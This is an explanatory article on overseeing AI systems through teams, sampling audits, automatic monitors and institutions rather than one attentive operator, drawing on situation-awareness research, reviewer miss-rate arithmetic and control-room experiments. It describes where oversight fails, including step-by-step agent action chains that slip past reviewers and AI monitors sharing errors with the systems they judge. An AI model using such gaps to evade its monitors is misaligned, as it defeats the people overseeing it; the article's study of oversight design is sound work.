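# System-level and distributed oversight of AI as an alternative to individual operator awareness

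## Operator awareness and the case for placing oversight elsewhere

In system-level oversight of artificial intelligence, people, tools and procedures together supervise an AI system, and no one person follows every decision. It is an alternative to an older and more familiar approach, in which a human operator watches an automated system, understands what it is doing and steps in when it errs. That approach developed in cockpits, control rooms and power plants. Lawmakers and AI companies have since adopted it, usually under the name "human in the loop". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems during use.

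The older approach to overseeing AI depends on what an individual operator knows at a given moment. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness and have measured it for more than thirty years.

### What an operator has to be aware of

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), she divided it into three levels in 1988: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, a cook heating milk sees foam gathering at the rim of the pan (perception), understands that the milk is close to boiling (comprehension), and expects it to run over within seconds (projection), so he lifts the pan. He can fail at any level. He may miss the foam because he is looking at his phone, see it but not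 know what it means because he has never boiled milk before, or know that the milk is nearly boiling but misjudge how fast it will rise. Each level depends on the one before it, so a cook who misses the foam cannot interpret it or use it to predict when the milk will boil over.

Operator awareness is the situation awareness of the one person whose job is to watch an automated system. It became the standard for judging supervision largely through accident reviews. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley cited a review of 175 military aviation mishaps in which situation awareness was the leading causal factor, and her own review of airline accidents between 1989 and 1992, where it was a major factor in 88% of those associated with human error. She argued that awareness drives decisions and decisions drive performance, so anyone who wants better performance should improve awareness. Accident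 reviews are rather weak support for this, since a crew that has crashed will nearly always turn out to have misread something. A later meta-analysis by Endsley, which the National Academies cite, provides better support. It found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, in which awareness predicted performance. The Academies treat awareness of an AI system, including its current status and likely next steps, as critical to overseeing it.

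Most of what a supervisor of good automation does, though, is wait.

### Why awareness fades when the machine is reliable

People tend to stop monitoring automation that works reliably, and it is hard to blame them. A cook whose hob cuts the heat just before milk boils over will stop watching after a few hundred pans without a spill.

Part of the problem is that operators lose vigilance over time. Norman Mackworth studied this in radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, summarizes later work in which most of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes of a watch. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the targets are rare, as when an operator supervises a machine that is working properly.

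Operators' attention also drifts to other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave non-pilots three tasks in a flight simulation: tracking, managing fuel and watching the engine systems for failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants who monitored the engines by hand caught over 70% of failures. Detection fell substantially when participants only backed up automated monitoring while doing the other two tasks, but it stayed high when backing up the automation was their only task. That gives some hope for a dedicated watcher, but a simulator has to produce failures often enough to count within a session, whereas Gouraud and colleagues describe operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours of use. Less reliable automation doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment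 that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working by hand.

Automation bias is a different fault, in which the person looks but takes the machine's answer in place of evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) notes that when cancer-detection software fails, readers who rely on it both miss more cancers and raise more false alarms.

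Over longer periods, the operator may lose track of the situation entirely. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and define it as the loss of one or more of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness when someone moves from controlling a system to watching it. For instance, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft. An operator in this state is slower to notice a failure, decide whether to act and find the right action, or fails to do so at all. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted both her distraction and a system design that did too little to detect and prevent it.

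In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an impossible task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend her point to AI agents, systems that carry out a task through many actions of their own. They argue that heavy use of agents wears down the skills that oversight needs, so people are least prepared for the rare cases in which they are needed most. Their evidence of lost skill is early, and some of it is self-reported by programmers. The vigilance research behind their argument is much older and stronger.

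### Knowledge, power and two kinds of error

Any overseer needs to know what the system is doing and have the power to change it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these conditions epistemic access and causal power. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision at hand: the state of the system, the risks, the available interventions and their effects. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, so a broken stop button does not provide it. They also require the person overseeing the system to be in a fit state to act and to want to do the job properly.

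Someone overseeing an AI system can easily have the power to intervene without knowing that they should, or the knowledge without the power. Uber's safety driver could have braked but did not know that she needed to. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it, whatever the members understood. Formal power can also be hard to use. Advisers in Poland's employment service were formally allowed to override the algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and too little training, and that local managers in some cases forbade overrides. Lacking power may also make people feel that they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less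 knowledgeable than those who had one, and less connected to the crash that followed. The finding concerns what people felt they knew, which may differ from what they did know.

Sterz and colleagues wrote their definition for a single overseer, but its two conditions do not require the same person to have both the knowledge and the power, provided that the knowledge reaches whoever has the power in time for them to act. System-level oversight relies on this possible division.

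How well any overseer performs, human or machine, comes down to two numbers. The miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer or monitor lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on noisy evidence, explains how the two relate, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates the ability to tell good from bad from the amount of evidence a person wants before raising an alarm. In its simplest version the ability is

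d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean in standard deviations. The article on the theory in the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, works through two people with the same d′ of about 2. One misses 16% and has a false alarm rate of 16%. The other misses only 2%, at the price of a false alarm rate of 50%. Apply those rates to 100,000 decisions, and suppose that 1,000 of them are wrong:

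| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Wrong decisions let through | Sound decisions blocked | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 16% | 16% | 160 | 15,840 | 84% |
| Suspicious | 2% | 50% | 20 | 49,500 | 50% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 99% |

The reviewer who approves everything has the best accuracy but provides no oversight, so accuracy alone is misleading. Because wrong decisions are rare, most alarms are false even for the balanced reviewer. Of the 16,680 decisions that reviewer blocked, only 840, or about 5%, were wrong, and someone has to sort through the rest.

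An organisation that relies on human review should therefore know how often its reviewers catch errors. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, treats this rate as something to measure or at least state as an assumption, and warns that mandatory review gives false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. One way to measure the rate, recommended by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, is to plant known bad outputs among those awaiting approval and count how many the reviewers catch. This test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

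### The arithmetic of checking every decision

Per-decision review means that a person checks each output or action before it takes effect. The staff it needs follows from a short formula:

reviewers = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ (60 × effective hours per reviewer).

If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 3,333 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, each can review 180 decisions, so the system needs about 556 reviewers, plus more to cover weekends, leave and second opinions on hard cases.

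The simplest way to reduce that number is to cut the time per decision. At 15 seconds each, 70 people would be enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops run at close to that pace, in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored how people approach the task and did not set out to measure missed errors, but reviewers would probably miss more errors with less time per decision. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval accumulate, also tends to raise the miss rate. Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, to slow the system down, pause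 less important agents or find more reviewers.

An organisation with enough at stake could handle the volume of decisions by hiring 556 reviewers, but hiring does not solve the problem of speed. Extra reviewers work in parallel, so they raise the number of decisions reviewed in a day without shortening the two minutes that one person needs for each. If an action completes in ten milliseconds, the system could finish 12,000 such actions in a row in that time. The organisation can hold each action until somebody approves it, but then the system runs at a human pace, which defeats much of the purpose of automating. If the organisation lets the action go ahead instead, the review no longer prevents anything. Sterz and colleagues make the same observation about power, noting that an overseer may be unable to press the button at all if the chance to override lasts a split second.

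Long chains of actions would make oversight difficult even if an AI agent worked slowly and did little, because the meaning of one action depends on the actions before it. An agent might copy customer records into a working folder at step 12 and share that folder with an outside contractor at step 60. Both steps look ordinary, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time may well approve both. To judge them properly, the reviewer has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it used, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that current interfaces do not support this. Reid and colleagues add that when several agents hand work to one another, no single log contains the whole course of reasoning. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small errors with large effects even when they read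 an agent's detailed step-by-step record. The reviewer may also lack expertise in the work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limit alongside speed as a reason human supervision does not scale easily.

The three obstacles often occur together but need different remedies. Checking fewer decisions helps with volume but not with speed, which requires either a check as fast as the action or a reliable way to undo the action. A long chain needs a check that covers the whole sequence.

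### Four other places to put oversight

A team divides monitoring among several people and their instruments. The most ambitious account of this is the theory of distributed situation awareness, which holds that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices. Team members each have less to follow than a lone operator would, but they have to know their own part well, pass on information when colleagues need it, and keep checking even though someone else is checking too.

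In a sampling audit, people fully review a randomly chosen share of decisions and use the results to estimate and correct errors in the rest. One per cent of 100,000 decisions is 1,000, which at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for six people. If ten of the thousand are wrong, the auditors can estimate the overall error rate at about 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. They have time to think, and they mainly need to be thorough, because any error they miss is also left out of the estimate. By the time they finish, however, about 990 other wrong decisions have probably taken effect, so the method suits mistakes that people can still correct.

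Where actions take milliseconds, only an automatic monitor can check each one without delaying it. Such a monitor is software, often an AI model, that checks another system's actions and blocks or flags some of them. People decide what it should block, choose the balance between misses and false alarms, and deal with whatever it flags. They also have to check the monitor, but one that is almost always right encourages the same complacency as any other reliable machine. Reid and colleagues also warn that an AI monitor may share the errors of the system it is judging.

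Institutional oversight happens mostly before and after operation. An organisation or public body decides whether and how anyone may use a system, and later checks on that use. Sterz and colleagues trace the call for it to critics who say that no rule should require people to supervise AI systems until there is evidence that they can. Managers and officials are expected to weigh such evidence, and to refuse or withdraw a system that others may already find useful.

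### The case for keeping someone aware

Many researchers would reply that these approaches still depend on operator awareness. However good the team, the audit or the monitor, at some point a person has to stop something or take over, and that person must understand the situation at that moment. According to the National Academies, the team member who needs a piece of information must have it, even if other members already do. The EDPS presents oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody has to assess what an AI agent does while it is doing it, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take, and reading its outputs afterwards does not reliably catch its errors.

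A person also cannot produce that understanding on demand. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos et al., 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people busy with another task often needed about 27 seconds to recover before taking control. Someone who answers an alarm has to rebuild all three levels of awareness, assess the risk and choose an action, possibly while the situation gets worse. A monitor that passes its hardest cases to an unprepared person may repeat the handover failures seen in cockpits.

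This is a serious objection, and the four alternatives do not avoid it just by spreading the work. But its strength depends on what the person has to do. A person can correct a particular action before it takes effect only if they know about it in time, and nobody will if the action lasts ten milliseconds. The National Academies concede that where AI works very fast or on very large volumes of data, nobody expects people to intervene before an error occurs, although people may still be able to turn the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. Mitchell and colleagues insist on the alert individual, but they also recommend audits and planted errors because, they argue, these remain effective "even as judgement degrades". To turn a system off, a person instead needs to know whether errors have become more common, which tasks are half finished, and who will be left without a service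 when it stops.

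## A frigate's operations room and the theory of distributed situation awareness

The operations room of a warship receives more information than one person could follow. Some of the crew watch radar, sonar and radio signals, others work out which contacts are dangerous, and others control the weapons, sometimes while facing threats from aircraft, ships and submarines at once. In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006) studied the operations room of a British frigate to learn what situation awareness means for such a group. They concluded that no single member holds all of it, and their paper became the foundation of the theory of distributed situation awareness. If they are right, the knowledge needed to oversee a machine could also be spread across a team and its instruments.

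### How the researchers mapped the crew's knowledge

The study took place at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy shore school with simulators of a Type 23 frigate's operations room. Crews faced simulated threats in separate air, surface and submarine scenarios. An observer sat behind one officer and plugged into that officer's console to hear every radio exchange. In the air scenario this was the anti-air warfare officer, who plans the defence against air attack. In the other two it was the principal warfare officer, who directs the ship's tactics, weapons and sensors. The researchers also recorded conversation off the radio, hand gestures and handwritten notes. The two officers had access to 20 external radio circuits, and even crew members who sat side by side talked mostly through headsets. Most of the information the crew shared passed through these two officers.

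Stanton and colleagues built three networks from the observations, interviews and an analysis of the crew's tasks. The social network links people who communicate with one another. The task network links seven goals: planning, identifying targets, assessing threats and allocating weapons, engaging targets, reassessing them afterwards, controlling outside resources such as helicopters, and positioning the ship.

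To build the knowledge network, the researchers first interviewed an expert, using a standard set of questions about what the person was looking for when making decisions, what information they had, and what would have led them to decide differently. They then picked out the "knowledge objects" in the answers, the things in the world that people detect, classify and manipulate. One answer, that the plan depends on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and the climate, gave three objects: threat, intelligence and weather. Finally, they joined the objects with labelled links such as "has", "knows" and "causes", so that each linked pair made a simple statement.

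The finished network had 64 knowledge objects. The researchers treated twelve as the core because they had five or more links, including threat, intent, range and weapons. Different objects were active in different tasks. Ten of the twelve were active when the crew engaged a target but only five when they identified one, and intelligence was active only during planning. This is why Stanton and colleagues define distributed situation awareness as activated knowledge for a specific task within a system. This awareness changes during the mission even if the same people stay in the room.

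The network is best read as a list of what a crew needs to know for this kind of mission. It comes largely from expert interviews, and the paper describes it as an ideal collection of knowledge, probably best put together after the event. The researchers did not score how well the crews fought, so the study cannot show that a crew with more of the network active would defend the ship better. They suspected that more active knowledge might also increase workload and uncertainty, and left that for later work.

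### Six propositions and a gas analyser

Stanton and colleagues explain the theory with a much smaller system than a frigate. A fire-fighter carries a handheld gas analyser near chemical fumes. The analyser measures the gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The fire-fighter reads the display, realises that he is at risk and needs to get out, and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander does not read the display, but decides from the pause alone that the gas endangers the crew and orders them back to their vehicles.

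The theory consists of six propositions, and the example illustrates each of them:

1. People and devices both hold situation awareness. The analyser holds the fact that toxic gas is present.
2. Each of them has a different view of the same scene. The analyser registers a gas level, the fire-fighter a danger to himself, and the commander a danger to the crew.
3. Whether two views overlap depends on the goals behind them. The analyser is there to detect gas, the fire-fighter to judge the risk, and the commander to choose the crew's response.
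4. Communication can consist of behaviour, custom and practice. The pause in the doorway works as a message, though a newcomer might not understand it.
5. Awareness holds a loosely connected system together. The analyser, the fire-fighter and the commander work as one system because each has some awareness of the gas and of the right response.
6. One member can make up for another's lack of awareness. A fire-fighter who does not know about the gas can learn of it from the analyser, a colleague or the commander.

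The sixth proposition describes something that can happen but might not. Suppose the fumes confuse the fire-fighter before he looks at the display. The analyser shows the right reading, but he does not pause, so the commander has nothing to act on and the crucial fact helps nobody, even though the system contains it. Or the fire-fighter might pause because his hose has snagged, and the commander would withdraw the crew unnecessarily.

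The paper is slightly inconsistent about how Endsley's three levels fit in. One passage gives the analyser, the fire-fighter and the commander each their own perception, comprehension and projection, while another suggests that the analyser perceives, the fire-fighter comprehends and the commander projects. Its account of the frigate is closer to the second reading. Junior crew who compile the picture perceive, the warfare officers comprehend and project, and the missile and electronic warfare directors carry out the response. This version is more useful for oversight because a team can divide up work that would overwhelm a lone operator, but it also makes every later stage depend on a message from an earlier one.

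### Compatible awareness

Contrary to a common view of teamwork, Stanton and colleagues argue that shared awareness, meaning that all members have the same understanding of the situation, is often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Someone who tracks a target needs detailed knowledge of a few things, while a commander needs a general grasp of many. If everybody tried to pass on everything they knew, the extra messages would add work and delay, and might mislead people. The team instead needs compatible awareness, meaning views that differ because the members have different jobs but that fit together. For instance, the missile director may not need to know why a warfare officer has judged an aircraft hostile, but both must mean the same aircraft.

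Members also need some idea of who knows what, which the paper calls "meta-SA". Someone with meta-SA knows whom to ask for a missing fact and who would want a fact they have just learned. Stanton and colleagues say that the links between members matter more to maintaining the system's awareness than the members themselves do. An organisation that wants a team to oversee something could therefore train members on who holds which information, instead of briefing everyone on everything.

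Compatibility is hard to assess because it requires telling a different view from a mistaken one. Two officers may describe a contact differently because they have different jobs or because one of them is wrong, and the frigate study has no measure that would separate these cases. Its knowledge network shows that "threat", "range" and "targets" were active, but it would look much the same for a crew that had mistaken an airliner for an attacker.

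### Whether a device can be aware

In a review of rival accounts, Endsley (2015) argued that critics had misunderstood her three-level model. She also argued that inanimate objects such as reports, displays and computers can hold data but are not aware of anything. In her view, the distributed theory confuses the sources of awareness with awareness itself, and information that a decision maker has not noticed is by definition not situation awareness. She allowed one exception in principle for a device that was itself a cognizant and independent decision maker.

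Her other objection is that if awareness is a property of the whole system, it seems to be enough for the necessary knowledge to be somewhere in that system, whether or not the person who has to act has it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, a commentary on the debate, agreed that the fallacies she had identified in discussions of the concept were real.

The disagreement about devices is partly verbal. Stanton and colleagues had written that devices have awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually relevant information", and Endsley would hardly deny that a gas analyser holds a reading. *State-of-Science*, a later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed after ice blocked the three probes that measure the aircraft's speed. The review describes the automated systems as unaware of the airspeed, and the crew as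 unaware of why the autopilot had disconnected and what they should do next. One can give the same account without calling a computer unaware, by saying that the aircraft had no valid speed reading and the crew did not understand why the autopilot had disconnected or know what to do next. The distributed theory is right that, under either description, an investigator has to look at the instruments and the pilots together.

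The verbal question is harder to dismiss for AI, because an AI agent that picks its own next action is closer to Endsley's exception than a gas analyser is. Salmon and Plant (2022), in *Distributed situation awareness*, see a pressing need to consider the awareness of advanced technologies such as automated vehicles. But an overseer can leave the question open. They need to know what information the AI agent has, what it will do with it, and whether anyone who could stop it has the same information.

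Endsley's objection about individuals matters more for oversight. Stanton and colleagues say that each person's view must be sufficient for that person's work, so they never claimed that it is enough for knowledge to exist somewhere in the system. They also say that their theory leaves out individual variables because other theories already cover them well. That is a fair division of labour for a research programme, but an organisation that adopted only the distributed theory could not explain why a particular person failed to notice a message that arrived.

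Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, develop the systems view further by arguing that systems, not individuals, lose awareness. They were answering the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who worried that accident investigators use "loss of situation awareness" to blame operators, but their argument also bears on Endsley's objection. Their main example is a collision at a level crossing near Kerang in Australia, where a lorry driver failed to respond to the warning lights and 11 train passengers died. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Official investigators found that the road, the railway and the warning devices played no causal role. Prosecutors charged the driver, and a jury acquitted him.

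Salmon and his co-authors found several other failures. Information about earlier near misses at the crossing had not spread through the system, the risk assessment tool had not raised enough concern, tight budgets had delayed an upgrade, and physical features of the site obscured the train. In their terms, a necessary "transaction" between parts of the system did not happen, because knowledge held in the system never reached the driver. This partly answers Endsley's objection, since it counts as a failure any case where knowledge does not reach the part of the system that needs it.

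This account is weak as an explanation, though, because anyone who studies an accident afterwards can find a message that ought to have been sent. The paper reasonably criticizes investigators for circular reasoning when they explain lost awareness by complacency and then infer the complacency from the lost awareness. But its own explanation, that a system loses awareness because awareness is an emergent property arising from the interaction of the parts, does not help a manager predict which system will lose it next. *State-of-Science* argues more modestly that models of individual, team and system awareness suit different problems and that investigators should choose among them accordingly, which seems the better position.

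### Experiments on teams

*Y is best* (Sorensen and Stanton, 2013) reports the most direct test of whether distributed awareness goes with good performance, and the doctoral thesis *Distributed Situation Awareness* (Sørensen, 2012) describes the experiment in detail. In it, 300 students in 60 teams of five sat in separate cubicles and played a strategy game on a chessboard, modelled on games used in military command training. Each student controlled one blue piece. The team had to take as many red pieces as possible and leave the neutral green and unknown yellow ones alone. It could take a red piece only by outnumbering it. Each team played eight games. In some the red pieces moved, and in some all the opposing pieces looked yellow until a blue piece came next to them.

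Team members could communicate only by instant message, and Sørensen controlled who could write to whom. Twelve teams used each of five structures. She measured the share of red pieces a team took (the target rate) and a fratricide rate, which rises with the number of other pieces the team took by mistake.

| Structure | Who could message whom | Target rate | Fratricide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Neighbours along a line | 0.39 | 0.02 |
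| Y | Neighbours along a line that forks at one end | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Circle | Neighbours around a ring | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Wheel | Everyone through one central member | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All-connected | Everyone with everyone | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The Y teams did best on both measures. They took only three wrong pieces, against 52 for the all-connected teams and 74 for the wheel teams. The other four structures hardly differed in how many red pieces they took. Oddly, the most mistakes came from the most centralised structure, the wheel, and the most open, the all-connected network, so neither more central control nor more freedom to talk can by itself explain the Y teams' advantage. Sørensen reports the differences between structures as totals and rates, without a significance test, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

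Sørensen measured awareness by running the teams' messages through text-analysis software and calculating what share of the concepts it found were relevant to the game. This share correlated very strongly with the target rate (r = 0.923) and moderately and negatively with the fratricide rate (r = −0.520). The all-connected teams produced the most concepts but the lowest share of relevant ones, which fits Stanton and colleagues' warning about too much communication.

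The correlation is impressive, but it is less clear what was correlated with performance. The list of relevant concepts included "red", "take" and "outnumber", but also "okay", "yes" and "hurry". A message that wrongly urged the team to take a green piece would still score well. Sørensen notes that "take" was the best-connected concept among the wheel teams, who took the most pieces that they should have left alone. Performance could also affect what teams talk about, since a winning team has more moves to discuss and a stuck one may start chatting about something else. The experiment shows that good teams talked about the task, but not that an organisation could improve a poor team by getting it to do so more.

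A later study of the same five structures makes the Y hard to recommend. In *Investigating information-processing performance of different command team structures*, Stanton, Rothrock and colleagues (2015) varied how familiar the problem was, how fast it changed and how good the team's information was. The structures did not generally perform as earlier research on teams had predicted. Highly centralised teams could do well as long as the problem was familiar, the information explicit and the environment stable. When conditions changed quickly, teams needed a high level of trust and synchronisation. A company that arranged its overseers around one central person might therefore get good results in routine operation and poor ones in an emergency.

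There is also evidence against the claim that different views are harmless. In *A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams*, Kitchin and Baber (2016) asked teams to spot a "rogue" vehicle in road traffic. In one version everyone saw the same information in the same format, and in the other each member had a different view. Teams were less accurate when the views differed, and communication between members did not change this. The result does not quite refute the theory, because its third proposition is that overlap depends on goals, and here everyone had the same goal. In a later thesis, *Modelling the dynamics of team situation awareness*, Kitchin (2019) found the opposite in other team tasks, where teams performed better and more accurately when they did not share information than when they concentrated on sharing it.

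The two findings could both be true if separate views suit people doing different jobs, and a shared view suits people who must all make the same judgement. Neither study tested this directly. If so, people who must all decide whether an AI agent has gone wrong should probably see the same evidence, while those handling different parts of the response can manage with less shared information.

### From spread-out knowledge to oversight

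The theory describes how knowledge spreads through a system. Someone setting up a team of overseers also needs to know how much knowledge is enough, who must act on it and who will be accountable for the result.

On the first of these, the theory offers a method but no standard. Sørensen came closest in an earlier part of the thesis. She analysed the game to predict which concepts a team would need, then checked whether those concepts appeared in five teams' messages and in their answers to questions afterwards. On a scale where 1 means every predicted concept appeared, the messages averaged between 0.56 and 0.75, depending on the version of the game, and the answers between 0.36 and 0.74. The frigate network is based on the same kind of questioning, so it may well have gaps. An organisation could use such a comparison to find topics that its overseers never mention. To set a pass mark, it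 would first have to learn how coverage relates to missed errors in its own work, which it cannot learn from a chessboard game. Yusuf and Baber (2022), in *Formalizing Distributed Situation Awareness in Multi-Agent Networks*, note that researchers have typically used maps like the frigate network to describe a team's information qualitatively, and they tried to formalise the theory.

The theory is even less help in deciding who must act. The frigate's knowledge network leaves out job roles, and naval rules assign authority on the ship instead. The principal warfare officer has tactical command in a mission with several threats. The officer of the watch, who keeps a visual lookout from the bridge, can overrule a manoeuvring order from the operations room if it seems dangerous. This is good oversight design because the officer has a separate source of information, a narrow question to answer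 and the power to refuse. But this power comes from the Navy, and a map of who knows what would not have produced it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, distributed awareness can supply epistemic access, but someone still has to assign causal power. Otherwise a warning may reach an organisation without anyone acting on it, or each member may try less hard because others are watching too, which psychologists call social loafing.

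The systems view is most awkward on answerability, and Salmon, Walker and Stanton illustrate the problem themselves. They imagine a court case in which a patient has died after a bad combination of drugs. The doctor testifies that the information was somewhere in the system but never reached him. Counsel then calls the next fourteen witnesses together, including the designer, the computer programmer, the nurses and the chief executive, and refers to them as "the system". The jury has to consider what lessons to learn. This is a sensible way to prevent the next death, but it is a poor way to decide who must answer for this one, because each of the fourteen can shift responsibility to the others.

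Their analysis of Kerang suggests a better approach. One person could have been responsible for passing on reports of near misses, another for the risk assessment, and another for the budget. If an organisation names an owner for each link before anything goes wrong, and gives that person the means to fix it, people can answer for the system without all the blame falling on whoever was closest to the accident. Each owner would have to know beforehand that the job is theirs, so a diagram drawn after an accident isn't enough.

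### An application to AI in air traffic control

*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) adds explicit rules of this kind to the theory. It combines distributed situation awareness with Endsley's three levels to specify a system of AI agents that would advise air traffic controllers in a simulator. Separate agents, some of them built on large language models, follow the traffic, process the weather and predict conflicts between aircraft. A supervising agent checks their conclusions for contradictions before anything reaches the controller.

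Hildebrandt avoids the dispute about whether machines can be aware by treating "artificial situation awareness" as ten engineering requirements. The first three correspond to perception, comprehension and projection. The system must also keep a history of operations, show the controller its internal state, estimate how busy the controller is, and record how it reached each output. It must reconcile conflicting assessments among its AI agents and monitor its own reliability. The remaining requirement, "governed activation", covers the step from knowing to acting, which the frigate study left to naval rules.

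Under governed activation, the system responds to each situation according to written rules that people can inspect. It can inform the controller, recommend an action, recommend one urgently, or prepare an action that the controller accepts with a single confirmation. The response depends on how severe the situation is, how much time remains, whether the consequences are reversible, who has authority, and the system's confidence. In Hildebrandt's example, an aircraft leaves its course to avoid bad weather and will come into conflict with another in four to five minutes. The system marks its recommendation as urgent and shows the controller the conflict, some ways to resolve it, and how controllers handled similar cases. The AI agents can read operational data but cannot send commands to operational systems.

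Hildebrandt rules out fully autonomous action because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The design therefore spreads knowledge over many AI agents but leaves the decision and the liability with the controller, who still needs operator awareness, though perhaps less than before. This arrangement is workable when there are four minutes to decide, but Hildebrandt warns that the messages between AI agents could make advice arrive too late. For urgent cases, he suggests ready-made responses and shorter chains of reasoning.

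Some of the difficulties are familiar from human teams. AI agents built on the same underlying model will probably make related mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and Hildebrandt thinks safety-critical systems may need a mixture of models. He considers self-monitoring the hardest of the ten requirements. In a simulator, designers can check the system's confidence against what happened, but in live operation they often cannot establish the right answer. Complacency also remains a problem. Below some level of diagnostic accuracy, the harm from controllers trusting bad advice may outweigh the benefit of the good advice. Hildebrandt has not yet validated the requirements. He plans to build a prototype and measure its effect on controllers' awareness, workload, trust and decisions.

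## Two people monitoring one automated plant

The simplest way to turn a lone operator into a team is to add a second person who does the same job. The frigate's officers each knew different things, but these two people watch the same machine for the same faults, and each should catch what the other misses.

Having two people monitor one plant is a form of what engineers call redundancy. If each checker misses one fault in ten, and the second catches nine-tenths of the faults that the first missed, together they miss one in a hundred. A third checker who does the same would reduce that to one in a thousand. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* recounts how the political scientist Jonathan Bendor did the same calculation for a car with separate brake circuits.

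This calculation assumes that the checkers' misses are independent, so the second is no more likely to miss a fault that the first missed. But some faults are hard for everybody to spot. If each checker misses one fault in ten, and the second misses half of the faults the first missed, the pair misses one fault in twenty instead of one in a hundred. Unlike brake circuits, people also know about each other, so they are prone to social loafing, in which each performs worse than they would alone.

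### A simulated control room

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether two people check an automated process more thoroughly than one. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked in a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. They had to calculate orders for chemicals, open and close valves to replace coolant, and monitor an automated system, all at the same time. The system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could check each report against the raw data, and a full cross-check meant opening two readings. If they did not start checking within five seconds, the chamber disappeared.

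Participants in one group worked alone. The researchers introduced each participant in the other group to a partner and told them that both would monitor the chambers, that a fault found by either would count for both, and that only the team's result mattered. A partition separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk. Each person completed 144 trials in about 48 minutes. The automation never failed, although participants believed it might, so the experiment measured how often people checked rather than how many faults they caught.

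| | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both members of a pair together | 125.00 | 87% |
| Calculated: two independent people at 78% each | 137 | 95% |
| Calculated: two independent people at 59% each | 119 | 83% |

People working alone left 22% of trials unchecked. Two such people checking independently would together leave about 5% unchecked (0.22 × 0.22) and cover 95%. The pairs covered only 87% because each member checked 59% of trials, compared with 78% for people working alone. Overlapping gaps do not explain the shortfall, since two independent people who each checked 59% would have covered slightly less, about 83%.

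The difference between the pairs' 125 checks and the single operator's 112.28 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. Their warning is fair, but a test on 36 people could easily miss a real gain. If the figures are taken at face value, pairs left 19 trials unchecked and one person left about 32. The second operator therefore added about 13 checks, rather than the 25 expected from the engineering argument.

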